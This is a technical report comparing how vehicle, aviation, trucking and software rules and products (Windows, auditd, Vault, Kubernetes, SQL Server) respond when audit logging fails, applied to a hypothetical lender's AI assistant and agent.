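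Each car needs a data recorder, formally a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, to show how the automated driving system and the driver interacted. It records when the system was switched on or off, when the system asked the driver to take over, and when an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a severe failure occurred. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and, where appropriate, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use. The log is small because it covers events rather than the full drive. A footnote in the United Nations text mentions a proposal for the recorder to hold 2,500 timestamps, corresponding to six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries first.

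Paragraph 6.2.3 allows the system to become active only if the driver deliberately activates it and seven conditions are met. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check and have no failure that affects its safe operation. The road and the surrounding conditions must be suitable, and the recorder must be operational. If any condition stops being met during the drive, the system must immediately begin a "transition demand", a request that the driver take control, unless the regulation specifies otherwise.

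When the recorder fails on the motorway, the handover works as follows.

1. The system detects that the recorder is no longer operational and starts the transition demand. The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The display shows a picture of hands on a steering control, and the car suspends any films or other activities on its built-in screens.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not bring the car to a standstill during this phase unless the traffic or another obstacle requires it.
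3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning escalates. It must now include a vibration or other physical signal unless the car is stationary.
4. The driver can take over by holding the steering control while steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the system. Simply taking hold of the steering control is enough if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of the driver's gaze.
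5. If the driver has not responded, the system may start a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A system that can change lanes may head for a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.
6. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car cannot move away without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, and only if the recorder is working again.

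During the handover, a car travelling at a steady 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds, then needs another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the driver never responds, the car drives itself for at least 19 seconds without a working recorder. Even this rule tolerates a short gap, because braking hard on a motorway is more dangerous than losing a few log entries.

The regulation permits an immediate minimum risk manoeuvre after a severe failure, which is one that affects the system's safe operation. A broken recorder would not normally count, because it does not impair the car's sensing or steering.

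The recorder normally logs each transition demand and its cause, but once it has failed, it cannot log the demand that its own failure triggers. If the car crashes eight seconds later, the last entry may be the activation of the system half an hour before, and investigators would need other evidence to establish whether the driver had taken over. An AI service can avoid this problem by recording the start of a log outage somewhere other than the failed log.

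The recorder must be able to inform the driving system that it is operational, but the provisions on the recorder in the United Nations text neither define "operational" nor set a test for it. A recorder that reported it was working while losing entries could therefore keep the system active. Shaw's database experiment shows how this can happen.

Regulators could impose such a strict rule because a driver must be available to take over before the system can start. A failed recorder is therefore inconvenient for the driver but doesn't end the journey. In the terms used for AI services, this is restricted service, because the car loses one automated function but still works as an ordinary car.

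The lender has no equivalent of that driver. If an employee needed five minutes to answer each question, replacing the assistant at 45 requests a second would take 13,500 people. Replacing even the agent, which handles one request a second, would take 600 people if each change took ten minutes. For most AI services, handing over to people in practice means queueing requests, many of which will wait until the log is back.

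On the other hand, the lender's requests can often wait, so refusing new changes at once is far less dangerous than stopping a car abruptly on a motorway. A borrower who wants to change an account number loses little if the change happens tomorrow, unless a loan payment is due today. The precedent is a good one for functions where automation is a convenience and the customer can wait or use another route, but a poor one for a service that people depend on from minute to minute and that has no staff behind it.

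### The pending rule for automated driving in general

A newer regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving systems more broadly, in vehicles from cars to buses and trucks. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the text at its June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. As of early December 2026, it is legally still a draft, although officials already refer to it by number.

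Unlike the older rule, Regulation 185 relies more on manufacturers' safety management, documented safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It still requires a recorder, as S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* confirms. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a fuller record than the one for lane keeping, with time-stamped events such as activation and fallback responses, plus continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around triggers such as collisions.

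It is less clear whether a failed recorder prevents such a vehicle from driving itself. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers how investigators retrieve the data and does not mention recorder failure. The recorder provisions are connected with Annex 8, and the UN working group moved its guidance there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Citing Regulation 185 as a halt rule, or as proof that regulators have abandoned one, would require checking the regulation and that annex first.

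The older answer might not fit automated vehicles, for two reasons. There may be no one on board ready to drive, so switching off the automation would mean stopping the vehicle with its passengers in it. The recorder data may also be stored away from the vehicle, in which case a lost network connection could interrupt recording even though every part of the vehicle was working. That is much closer to the situation of an AI service that sends its records to a remote collector. A local spool would be the obvious remedy in both cases.

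The details may change further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the official guidance on Regulation 185 is due for adoption in March 2027, and a new working group is set to take over questions about the recorder and submit proposals by January 2029. A British paper from September 2026 raised questions about what the recorder should do after a vehicle reaches a safe stop.

### Aircraft that may finish the flight

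TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the recorder in an automated vehicle to an aircraft's black box. The devices do similar jobs, but US aviation law treats a failure very differently, allowing a pilot whose recorder fails in flight to continue to the destination.

Section 91.609 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*) generally requires a flight data recorder on US-registered aircraft that were built after 11 October 1991 and have more than one turbine engine and at least ten passenger seats. A similar aircraft with six or more passenger seats generally needs a cockpit voice recorder if it also requires two pilots. The flight data recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the voice recorder must run from the checklist before the flight to the final checklist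 after it.

If either recorder fails after take-off, the operator may "continue a flight as originally planned". This is partly because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but the rule also does not require it to land early at another airport, which it usually could. A failed recorder does not make the flight more likely to crash, and the regulators evidently did not think one missing recording justified the cost and risk of an unplanned landing.

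The restriction applies to the next take-off and depends on the operator. Airlines and other certificate holders must meet the recorder requirements in the rules they are certified under. Section 91.609 lets them take off with a failed recorder only if it can't be repaired where they are and they are flying to a place where it can. It also permits test flights with the recorder switched off, and flights that deliver a newly acquired aircraft to the place where its recorder will be installed.

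Operators without an air carrier or commercial operator certificate, such as a company flying its own staff, have more freedom. They may fly for up to 15 days while their recorder is broken or away for repair. The maintenance records must show the date of failure, and a placard in view of the pilot must show that the recorder is inoperative. They can have up to 15 more days if a certificated pilot or authorised maintenance person certifies in those records that the repair or replacement needs more time.

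These conditions do not replace the missing flight data. The maintenance entry and the placard record that the gap exists, and the time limit keeps it from becoming permanent. The second period is harder to get than the first because a named person has to certify that it is necessary. An AI operator could easily adopt the same arrangement, with a short first period and an extension only if a named person signs the reason for it.

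The permission to finish a flight supports letting an AI agent finish work it has begun, but not letting it accept new requests for the rest of the afternoon. A flight is a single task already under way, and abandoning it may do harm. For the lender, the closest equivalent is a change of payment details that the agent has started but not yet confirmed. If the agent has closed the old payment route and not opened the new one, finishing the change is probably safer than stopping. But that work takes only seconds or minutes. Accepting a new request is more like a take-off, which the aviation rule restricts much more tightly, and a service that receives 50 requests a second would be starting new work 50 times a second.

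AI services should not copy the number of days either. In 15 days, a private aircraft that makes two flights a day would complete 30 unrecorded flights, while the lender's agent would make about 1.3 million unrecorded changes. If customers disputed one change in 10,000, the lender would face about 130 disputes without evidence. A limit for an AI service should therefore account for the number and importance of the missing records as well as the time.

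Flight recorders also differ from the lender's log in purpose. Investigators use them mainly to find the causes of accidents, which are rare, and most recordings are never needed. Operators must keep the recorded information for at least 60 days after an accident or other reportable occurrence that ends the flight. The US aviation authority does not use cockpit voice recordings to impose civil penalties or take action against certificates. The lender's log is also needed to settle ordinary disputes and correct individual mistakes. Someone is therefore much more likely to need a particular log record, which weakens the case for tolerating a gap.

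### Trucks that switch to paper

Many commercial truck drivers in the US must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically so that inspectors can check whether drivers have exceeded their permitted hours. If the device malfunctions, section 395.34 of Title 49 allows the driver to keep driving, within limits, and record the hours on paper.

The driver must give the employer written notice of the malfunction within 24 hours. The driver must also reconstruct the records for the current day and the previous seven days, unless the driver already has copies or can still get them from the device. The driver then keeps records by hand until the device works again. The employer must repair or replace the device within eight days of discovering the fault or hearing about it from the driver, whichever comes first. If the employer needs longer,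 it can ask the regulator for an extension within five days of the driver's notice.

A paper log works here because drivers know when they started and stopped driving. It has most of the information inspectors need, although it is easier to falsify than an electronic log. The time limit reduces that risk because a dishonest operator can't leave a device broken for months. It also makes sense to require drivers to reconstruct the previous week's records, because the hours they may drive depend on their recent work as well as today's.

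Of the transport rules, this is probably the best precedent for a backup log, because it allows a weaker record but requires prompt notice and repair by a deadline. The lender's staff cannot write down 50 requests a second, so its backup log must be automatic. At half a kilobyte per request, a log covering all three functions for eight days would need only about 17 GB.

The truck rule supports continuing to operate with a reduced record only when that record still contains the facts in dispute. The lender's backup log would not settle a complaint about the assistant's advice. An eight-day limit would also be very long for software that an engineer can often repair in an afternoon.

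### The rules compared

The "time limit" column shows how long activity may continue without the normal record.

| Rule | What the operator records | May activity continue? | Time limit | Substitute record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Brokers' required business records | No stop rule, but missing records can bring penalties | None stated | Backup system or other redundancy |
| MiFID II | Client orders and related calls and messages | No express ban, but firms must take all reasonable steps to record | None stated | Written notes in exceptional circumstances, under ESMA's 2020 statement |
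| DORA logging standard | System access, changes, operations and network traffic | No stop rule, but firms must be able to detect the failure | None stated | None specified |
| FINRA guidance on AI | Prompts, outputs and model versions, as good practice | No stop rule | None stated | None specified |
| German till rule | Sales, with a security module to protect the data | Yes, if only the module has failed | Until repair, which the shop must pursue without delay | The till's own records, with the outage documented and visible on receipts |
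| UN Regulation 157 | Activation, handovers, emergencies and collisions | Automated driving must end, but the driver can continue | The length of the handover | None |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Activation, fallback responses and collision data | Unclear from the published summaries | Unclear | Unclear |
| 14 CFR 91.609, airlines and other certificate holders | Flight data and cockpit sound | Yes, for the current flight and certain special flights | The end of that flight | None |
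| 14 CFR 91.609, other operators | Flight data and cockpit sound | Yes | 15 days, plus 15 with a certified reason | None for the flight data, but a maintenance entry and placard mark the gap |
| 49 CFR 395.34, truck drivers | Driving and duty hours | Yes | Eight days, unless the regulator extends it | Paper logs |

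## How existing software halts when it cannot log

Operating systems, databases and security services have been able to halt on audit failure for decades. They differ mainly in how much they stop. Windows can shut down the whole computer, Solaris can suspend every action it would have recorded, and HashiCorp Vault refuses individual requests. In most of these products, either the halt rule or auditing itself is off by default, so an operator that has never checked the settings will probably continue without records.

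Each product's rule protects only the log that the product writes. Suppose the lender's model runs on a Windows server and the collector for the model's audit records crashes. Windows does not halt, because it can still write its own Security log, and the model goes on answering without records. To stop the model, the lender needs a similar rule in its own serving software. The existing products still matter because they offer designs to copy and because a model service that depends on one of them can stop when that product's log fails.

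### What the security criteria say about full storage

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), which graded computer systems by how well they protected sensitive information. Class C2, the second-lowest passing grade, and all higher classes required an audit log. The C2 criteria list the events a system must be able to record and the contents of each entry, and require the log to be protected against tampering and destruction. They include no rule for what a system should do when the log runs out of space.

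A companion guide on auditing, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, covers that case. The system should warn its operator as storage runs low. Once storage is full, the guide gives five examples of an appropriate response:

- stop the system and require a reboot;
- write records to a temporary medium, protected as well as the main one, and move them later;
- delay or slow down any action that needs the audit log;
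- stop until staff free some space;
- stop auditing entirely, if the security administrator decides to.

A C2 system could therefore keep running without an audit log if the administrator had chosen to allow it. The guide calls the reboot option valid but warns that it creates "a severe threat of denial-of-service attacks", because an attacker who can fill the log can stop the system.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, later replaced the TCSEC. It is a catalogue, and an evaluation covers only the requirements that a product's own specification, or a shared "protection profile" for that type of product, takes from it. Common Criteria (2022) has one requirement for action when stored records pass a set limit and another, FAU_STG.5, for full storage. The author of the specification chooses one of three responses to full storage and may add others:

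- ignore audited events, which means letting them happen without a record;
- prevent audited events, except those by an authorised user with special rights;
- overwrite the oldest records.

The second choice includes an exception that lets an administrator log in and clear the log, even though logins are normally audited. An AI service that refuses all unrecorded requests needs a similar exception for the staff who repair it.

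The "prevent" option also covers only audited events. If the lender recorded the agent's account changes but not the assistant's answers, this option would stop the agent and leave the assistant running. The standard's strictest option is therefore closer to restricted service than to a full shutdown.

### Microsoft's claim about certification

Windows has a policy named "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits". According to Microsoft's reference page for the policy, TCSEC C2 and Common Criteria certification required Windows to prevent events that it could not log, and Microsoft met this requirement by halting the system.

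Microsoft's claim is only partly right. The C2 text contains no such requirement, and the Common Criteria allow a product to ignore events or overwrite records instead. The best support for the claim is the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which carried the C2 level over into the Common Criteria. It requires systems to be able to prevent auditable events by ordinary users when the log is full. But a note in the profile also allows other configurable options, such as ignoring events or switching to a degraded mode, as long as prevention is also available.

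Microsoft's *Appendix B*, which matches Windows 2000 audit events to the system's certification requirements, cites sections of that profile. So Windows 2000 needed some way to prevent unrecorded events, but it did not have to shut down the whole computer, and the profile did not require every customer to turn the option on.

Some certified configurations were stricter. Trusted Solaris, a high-security version of Sun's operating system, had a policy that let work continue while the system only counted the audit records it dropped. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration* warns that this policy must be off in an evaluated configuration, the setup that customers had to match if they needed a certified system.

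The claim that certification requires this Windows policy is out of date for current versions. The security specification for the evaluation of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) has requirements for generating audit records and, for one component, selecting which events to record, but none for handling full audit storage. A Common Criteria profile for mobile devices, *PP MDF V3.3*, made overwriting audit records mandatory in 2015. Operators may still have other good reasons to turn on the Windows policy.

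### NIST's optional shutdown control

AU-5, the control on logging failures in NIST Special Publication 800-53, has five optional enhancements. NIST groups its controls into standard sets, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools lists which baselines include each part of AU-5.

| Part of AU-5 | What it adds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
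| Base control | An alert, plus any action the organisation chooses | Low, moderate and high |
| (1) | A warning when log storage reaches a set percentage | High |
| (2) | Real-time alerts for chosen failures | High |
| (3) | Rejecting or delaying network traffic that would exceed log capacity | None |
| (4) | Full shutdown, partial shutdown or a degraded mode, unless an alternate log exists | None |
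| (5) | An alternate log | None |

Enhancement (4) is in no baseline, so an organisation can meet the baseline for high-impact systems without any automatic halt. The organisation has to choose to add the halt, or be subject to another rule that requires it.

An organisation that adopts enhancement (4) must specify which failures trigger it and how much of the system stops. The lender might specify that the agent stops when neither the central log nor the spool accepts records, while the assistant keeps running. It should also define "alternate log" carefully, because enhancement (5) lets each organisation decide what its alternate log does, so the lender's small backup log could be enough to keep the agent running. The rule should require that log to be accepting records at the time.

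### Windows

The Windows policy controls a registry entry called CrashOnAuditFail. Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail* gives it three values:

- 0 means the feature is off, and Windows continues even if it cannot write to the Security log;
- 1 means the feature is on, and Windows halts if it cannot record an event there;
- 2 means the feature has halted the computer, and only administrators can log on.

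When Windows is set to halt on audit failure, it usually does so because the Security log is full, but an overflow of the internal queue that feeds the log can also cause a halt. Windows then displays stop error C0000244 and the words "Audit Failed". After a restart, an administrator logs on, saves a copy of the log if needed, clears it and sets the CrashOnAuditFail registry value back to 1. An administrator in a hurry might set it to 0 instead, which would get the computer running but stop it from halting at the next audit failure.

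The value of 2 is a good design to copy because it persists after a restart, so switching the computer back on does not by itself return it to normal service. An AI service without an equivalent could crash, restart automatically and begin taking requests while its log was still broken.

According to Microsoft, a full log normally triggers the halt only if Windows is set never to overwrite events, or to overwrite them only after a certain number of days. If Windows may overwrite old events whenever it needs space, the log never fills up, so an inspector could find the halt policy enabled on a computer that is losing its oldest records.

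The halt is also abrupt. Microsoft warns that it can damage applications or data, because Windows can protect the structure of the file system but not the contents of every open file. On a model server, the lost data could include audit records waiting in memory. If the lender's server held 30 seconds of records in a memory queue when Windows halted to protect its own log, 1,500 records would be lost.

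### Linux

On Linux, a background program called auditd writes the operating system's audit records to disk. An administrator chooses a separate response for each type of failure, including a full disk, a disk error and an overflow of the program's internal queue. For a full disk, the main choices are:

- ignore the problem;
- write a warning to the general system log;
- delete the oldest log file and continue;
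- suspend logging;
- switch to single-user mode, in which only an administrator can work;
- shut down the computer.

The "suspend" option stops auditd from writing records but leaves the computer running. An operator could easily choose it expecting a halt and end up with a service that runs without logging. The configuration file supplied with auditd uses this option for both full disks and disk errors. After freeing some space, an administrator must restart auditd or signal it to resume.

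The Linux kernel has its own setting for what to do when it can't pass records to auditd. At 0, the kernel does nothing; at 1 (the default), it prints a message; and at 2, it deliberately crashes the computer. If an operator configures auditd to shut the computer down when the disk is full but leaves the kernel setting at 1, the computer keeps running even when the kernel's queue overflows and records are lost.

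A compliance check can miss these gaps. STIG Viewer's *V 253089* (2026) reproduces a US defence check that auditd, on one version of Linux, takes "appropriate action" when its internal queue is full. The accepted actions are switching to single-user mode, shutting down or writing a warning to the system log. A computer can pass with the warning alone, which alerts staff to lost records but does not stop the loss.

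### Solaris and macOS

Solaris came closer to the "prevent" option in the Common Criteria. According to Oracle's *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide*, when every audit file system was full, the system suspended all auditable actions while the audit program repeatedly checked for free space. Work could resume once staff made room. An administrator could instead set Solaris to drop records, or choose a policy called "ahlt", short for "audit halt", to shut the machine down.

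Suspension is less disruptive than a shutdown because nobody has to restart the machine or repair damaged files. But to a user, a suspended action looks like a frozen program. A customer waiting for the lender's agent to change an account number would not know whether to keep waiting or try again, so an AI service that copied Solaris should also tell the customer clearly that the action is suspended.

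macOS uses the same policy name. Tenable's *Big Sur*, a configuration check from a security company, puts "ahlt" in the file that controls auditing, so that the Mac shuts down if it cannot record an event. The usual setting in that file is "cnt", which lets programs continue. Apple has deprecated this audit system and has shipped macOS with it off since version 14, so the halt policy has no effect on a newer Mac until an administrator turns auditing on.

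### Why official guides disagree

US defence rules often make shutdown the default. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists rules that require application servers, and gateways that inspect traffic between networks, to shut down when logging fails, "unless availability is an overriding concern". The macOS check on Tenable's site, which also carries a defence rule number, justifies shutdown on the grounds that malicious activity could go undetected once auditing fails.

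The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used configuration benchmarks, took the opposite position on Windows. In an older version of its benchmark, which Tenable reproduces, CIS tells administrators to disable the shutdown policy, citing unplanned system failures and the work of managing full logs. Tenable's copy also includes Microsoft's warning that the policy stops a backup operator from denying having copied data, but could let an attacker shut down a server by flooding the log with sign-in attempts.

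Both positions are reasonable for their audiences. A military network may hold secrets whose unrecorded theft would be worse than a day without service, whereas for an ordinary company a full log is a more likely problem than a spy filling it. The positions are also closer than they look, because the availability exception lets the owner of a defence system keep it running. Under the same list on ATO Pathways, login services should queue records locally while their connection is down and overwrite the oldest ones. A login service that shut down could lock out everyone who relied on it, including the people trying to fix the problem.

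For the lender, the flooding attack is the more serious objection. Anyone can send questions to its assistant, which already produces most of the log data. If all three functions share a spool and halt together when it is full, an outsider could stop credit scoring by using a script to send the assistant many long questions. Giving each function separate storage removes most of this risk.

### Vault and the refusal of single requests

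HashiCorp Vault stores passwords, encryption keys and other secrets and gives them to authorized programs. Its audit log covers every request and response, apart from a short list of administrative paths such as health checks. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, a new Vault server has no sinks, which Vault calls "audit devices", so it keeps no audit log until an administrator enables one. After that, Vault will not respond to a request unless at least one enabled sink has recorded it.

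This rule is a good model for an AI service. It applies to each request separately, so a brief fault affects only the requests that arrive during it, and nobody has to restart a computer afterwards. The operator can also add sinks in different places, but an investigator then has to combine all their logs, because each may contain records the others lack.

The rule can also halt an AI service whose own log is working. If the lender's agent fetches the password for the payments database from Vault before each change, a full log disk on the Vault server stops the agent. The lender's staff would see failed account changes and might spend time examining the model before they thought of Vault.

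A service that withholds its response when logging fails may already have acted on the request. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* includes an error message showing that Vault failed to log its response to a request for a new certificate. By then, Vault may already have created the certificate, although the requester never received it. In the lender's case, the equivalent would be changing the borrower's account and then withholding the confirmation, and the borrower would probably try again. To avoid this, a service must save a record of the request before it acts, and treat a failure to record the outcome as a separate problem.

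### Sinks that return errors and sinks that hang

Vault treats a sink that returns an error differently from one that hangs, as the frozen database did in Shaw's tests. HashiCorp calls a hang a blocking failure and considers it more likely with a network sink than with a local disk.

The difference between an error and a hang matters most when Vault has two sinks, such as a local file and a remote collector. If the collector returns an error, Vault writes to the file and completes the request. If the collector hangs, the request hangs too, even though the file still works. The second sink therefore protects the service from errors but adds another way for it to stall. If each sink hung for one hour a year, at different times, the service would be down for two hours rather than one.

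*Vault become slow/unresponsive when one of 2 audit devices is getting slow*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, describes a similar problem that an operator encountered in February 2025. The server ran Vault 1.18.0 and sent audit logs to a local file and, over the network, to a security monitoring system. The local disk had plenty of space. When the security monitoring system began to time out, Vault logged about 8,000 error messages in 20 minutes. Vault kept running but became so slow that the operator's own monitoring could no longer collect measurements from it. The operator reported reproducing the problem within minutes by adding a three-second delay to a test connection.

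HashiCorp's documentation does not describe this half-working state. In the forum case, Vault abandoned each attempt after a time limit, so requests could eventually continue, but the delays made the service nearly unusable. The lender would have the same trouble. At 50 requests a second, a three-second wait for the log would leave about 150 requests waiting at any moment. If the server could handle only 100 at once, the queue would keep growing until the sink recovered.

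The operator considered switching the connection to UDP, a network protocol that sends data without waiting for confirmation. This would prevent most hangs, but records could disappear in transit without any error. The operator found this acceptable because the local file held a full copy. Without that copy, the change would replace a visible outage with the risk of losing records unnoticed.

In another forum post, *Audit device throwing errors*, glisav reported that Vault 1.15.6 and 1.16.0 kept answering requests although their counts of audit failures had risen above one. Vault's only sink was a file device that wrote to the program's standard output. This may mean that Vault answered requests it had not recorded, which would contradict the documentation. But the post does not show what happened to the requests whose records failed. Vault may have refused those few and answered the rest,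 so the report is a reason to test the behaviour but does not prove a fault.

A user replying in the same discussion named record size as a cause of failures. The user recalled that the Linux system log had a default limit of about 8 KB per message, and had raised it to 32 KB. HashiCorp also lists oversized messages among the reasons that Vault stops responding. The lender's ordinary record is 20 KB, so a sink with an 8 KB limit would reject it every time. If only unusually long conversations exceeded the limit, the lender might see occasional refusals and not suspect the log.

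To restore Vault, staff must repair the failed sink. They free or add space if a disk is full, and restart the collector or repair the connection if a network sink has failed. HashiCorp warns that staff cannot fix the problem by adding another sink or changing the file's location, because Vault handles those commands as requests and cannot complete any requests. Staff should therefore set up the second sink in advance. Vault returns to service immediately once the blocked sink accepts records again.

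### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across many machines, and many companies use it to run their models. Its API server receives every instruction to the system, such as a command to start a new version of a model, but keeps no audit log of them until an administrator supplies a policy on what to record. A lender could use this log to find out who deployed a faulty model, but not what output a customer received from it.

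Records go to a local file, to a remote service through a "webhook", or to both. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three modes:

- In batch mode, the default for the webhook, the server holds records in memory and sends them in groups. When the buffer is full, it drops new records.
- In blocking mode, the default for the file, the server waits for each attempt to write a record before it responds.
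- In blocking-strict mode, the server also rejects a request if it fails to log the request's arrival.

Despite its name, blocking mode does not block a request when the log write fails. In the source code published by Kubernetes (2017), this mode discards the result of the write and always reports success. Only blocking-strict mode passes the failure on. In blocking mode, the server ignores the error if the disk is full, but waits if the disk hangs. A slow log therefore delays every request, which is the main disadvantage of a strict rule, and there is still no guarantee that a record exists.

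In batch mode, the buffer holds 10,000 records by default. At the lender's rate of 50 records a second, it would cover an outage of about 200 seconds. This is enough time for a collector to restart, but not for an engineer to wake up and replace an expired key. The server would also lose the buffered records if it crashed.

Operators can accidentally defeat even blocking-strict mode. It rejects a request only if logging fails at the RequestReceived stage, before the server acts. The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation omits records at that stage to avoid logging each request twice. If an operator copied that policy and then turned on blocking-strict mode, the server would carry out requests even when it could not log them.

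If the strict mode works as intended, the server accepts instructions again once it can write to the log. Until then, models that are already running will mostly continue to answer, but staff may be unable to replace or stop them through Kubernetes. If a model is faulty while the audit disk is full, the strict rule blocks the command that would remove it, so the lender should have another way to cut off traffic to the model.

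### SQL Server and MongoDB

Microsoft's SQL Server database lets an administrator choose among three responses when it cannot write to its audit log. CONTINUE, the default, lets work go on without records while the database keeps trying to write them. SHUTDOWN stops the whole database server. FAIL_OPERATION rejects any action that would produce an audit record and allows everything else.

FAIL_OPERATION is the closest of the three to what the lender needs. If the database audits changes to payment details but not ordinary reads, the agent can't change those details during a logging outage, but the assistant can still look up a loan balance. The rule applies to every program that uses the database, so the lender would have some protection even if the agent's own software kept running after a logging failure.

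After a SHUTDOWN, the database may refuse to start again because the audit log is still broken. An administrator can start it in single-user mode, repair the log's destination and restart normally. Single-user mode treats the setting as CONTINUE for that session, so the repair itself may go unrecorded, and the administrator should keep separate notes.

SQL Server normally waits up to a second before it forces audit records out to their destination, so a crash can lose the most recent records under any of the three settings. An administrator can set this delay to zero if the database must write each record before continuing.

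The MongoDB database has no comparable audit setting for choosing what happens when logging fails. Its paid edition first holds audit events in memory. When somebody changes data, it writes the audit event to disk before it writes the change to its journal, the file it uses to recover after a crash. A change that survives a crash should therefore have an audit record. A client is safe from the kind of loss Shaw produced only if it also waits for the change to reach the journal before treating it as final.

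This order of writing protects changes to data but does not cover reads in the same way, and an operator cannot infer from it how the database will handle customers' requests when the audit disk is full. To find out, the operator can fill the audit disk of a test server running the same version, then try both a read and a change.

### The products compared

| Product and setting | Trigger | Scope of halt | Default | Recovery |
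|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, CrashOnAuditFail | Security log full, or its internal queue full | Whole computer | Off | Administrator logs on, clears the log and resets the value to 1 |
| Linux, auditd | Full disk, disk error or full queue, each with its own setting | None, all ordinary users or the whole computer | Suspends logging on a full disk, and the computer continues | Free space, then resume or restart auditd |
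| Linux kernel, failure value 2 | Kernel cannot pass records to auditd | Whole computer | Prints a message and continues | Restart and repair auditd |
| Solaris | All audit file systems full | All auditable actions | On, if auditing is on | Free space |
| macOS, "ahlt" | System cannot record an event | Whole computer | Off | Restart and free space |
| Vault | No sink records the request, or any sink hangs | Every audited request | On once a sink exists, but a new server has none | Repair the failed sink |
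| Kubernetes, batch | None, because the server drops records when its buffer is full | None | On for the webhook | Restore the destination, though dropped records stay lost |
| Kubernetes, blocking | A hanging write delays requests, but an error does not stop them | None after an error | On for the log file | Restore the destination |
| Kubernetes, blocking-strict | Server cannot log a request's arrival | That request | Off | Restore the destination |
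| SQL Server, SHUTDOWN | Database cannot write an audit record | Whole database server | Off | Start in single-user mode, repair the destination and restart |
| SQL Server, FAIL_OPERATION | Database cannot write an audit record | Audited actions only | Off | Repair the destination |

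## Choosing between halting, restricting and continuing

Operators should decide separately for each function of a service how to respond to a failed log, and do so well before the log fails, or a supplier may make the choice for them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' programs on a service called ECS, which has two logging modes. In blocking mode, a program waits when it can't hand over its log output, while in non-blocking mode it carries on and may lose some of that output. AWS's *Amazon ECS adds the ability to set a default log driver blocking* (2025) gives business-critical transactions and legally required records as reasons to choose blocking. On 25 June 2025, AWS made non-blocking the default to put availability ahead of logging. An operator that had never set the mode could therefore go from halting to continuing without changing anything.

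AWS's two reasons are a sensible start, but they leave out how a refusal would harm the user. The lender's agent and assistant also need different responses when logging fails, even though they share one model.

### Five questions for each function

The lender can settle most cases by asking five questions about each function, in this order:

1. Does a law, a contract or the provider's instructions forbid the function to run without its normal log? If so, the function must stop when the log fails, whatever the other answers are.
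2. Can staff undo the action? They can correct a credit score before the lender pays out a loan, but may never recover a payment that has reached a thief. Undoing an action often requires the missing record.
3. Does anyone act on the log while events unfold? If fraud staff watch it for suspicious changes, a failed log also disables a live safeguard, and the operator should treat it as seriously as a broken safety filter.
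4. What does refusal cost the user? Some users can wait or telephone instead, while others may suffer real harm.
5. Is there a backup log that holds the facts someone would later need? If so, the function can usually continue on it for a limited time.

For the agent, nearly every consideration favours refusing new changes. A diverted loan payment may be impossible to recover, fraud staff may be watching the changes as they happen, and most customers can wait a day. The case for keeping the assistant running is stronger, because staff can correct most wrong answers afterwards, nobody watches the answers live, and a halt would turn away 45 requests a second.

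The choice is harder for credit scoring. The provider's instructions may forbid scoring without a log, in which case the lender has to halt it. If they don't, the lender can hold applications in a queue for an hour with little harm.

The first question also covers the model supplier's terms. AWS's *Data retention* describes a "no record, no service" rule already in operation on Bedrock, its service for accessing AI models. AWS blocks requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models unless the customer's settings let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days for possible human review. Customers need approval for an exemption. However, AWS checks the setting, so this rule alone would not stop the service if storage failed while the setting was correct.

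### The case for halting

Every later investigation, correction or proof depends on the record, so a lender that serves customers without one exposes them to a risk that they can't see and never agreed to. If the lender refuses service instead, customers at least know about it and can try again.

A missing record can also benefit the operator. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a borrower that a loan has no early repayment fee. If the lender has no record of the answer, the borrower will probably have to pay the fee. An operator that is allowed to keep running without a log therefore has little reason to hurry the repair, and a dishonest one has a reason to let the log fail. Halting changes this because the operator loses money as soon as the service stops.

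The experience of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, shows how easily audit records become the first thing staff give up when a service is in trouble. GitLab's audit event streaming feature sends records of activity to systems that its customers choose. GitLab's *2026-03-09* (2026) reports that staff disabled this streaming on one group of servers to relieve delays elsewhere. By 12 May, staff had postponed audit records to deal with another incident, and a week later they dropped every customer's streamed records for about three hours. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2026) calls that last decision correct because it prevented a much wider outage, and it probably was. Still, it was the third time in about ten weeks that staff had disrupted audit records to relieve the service.

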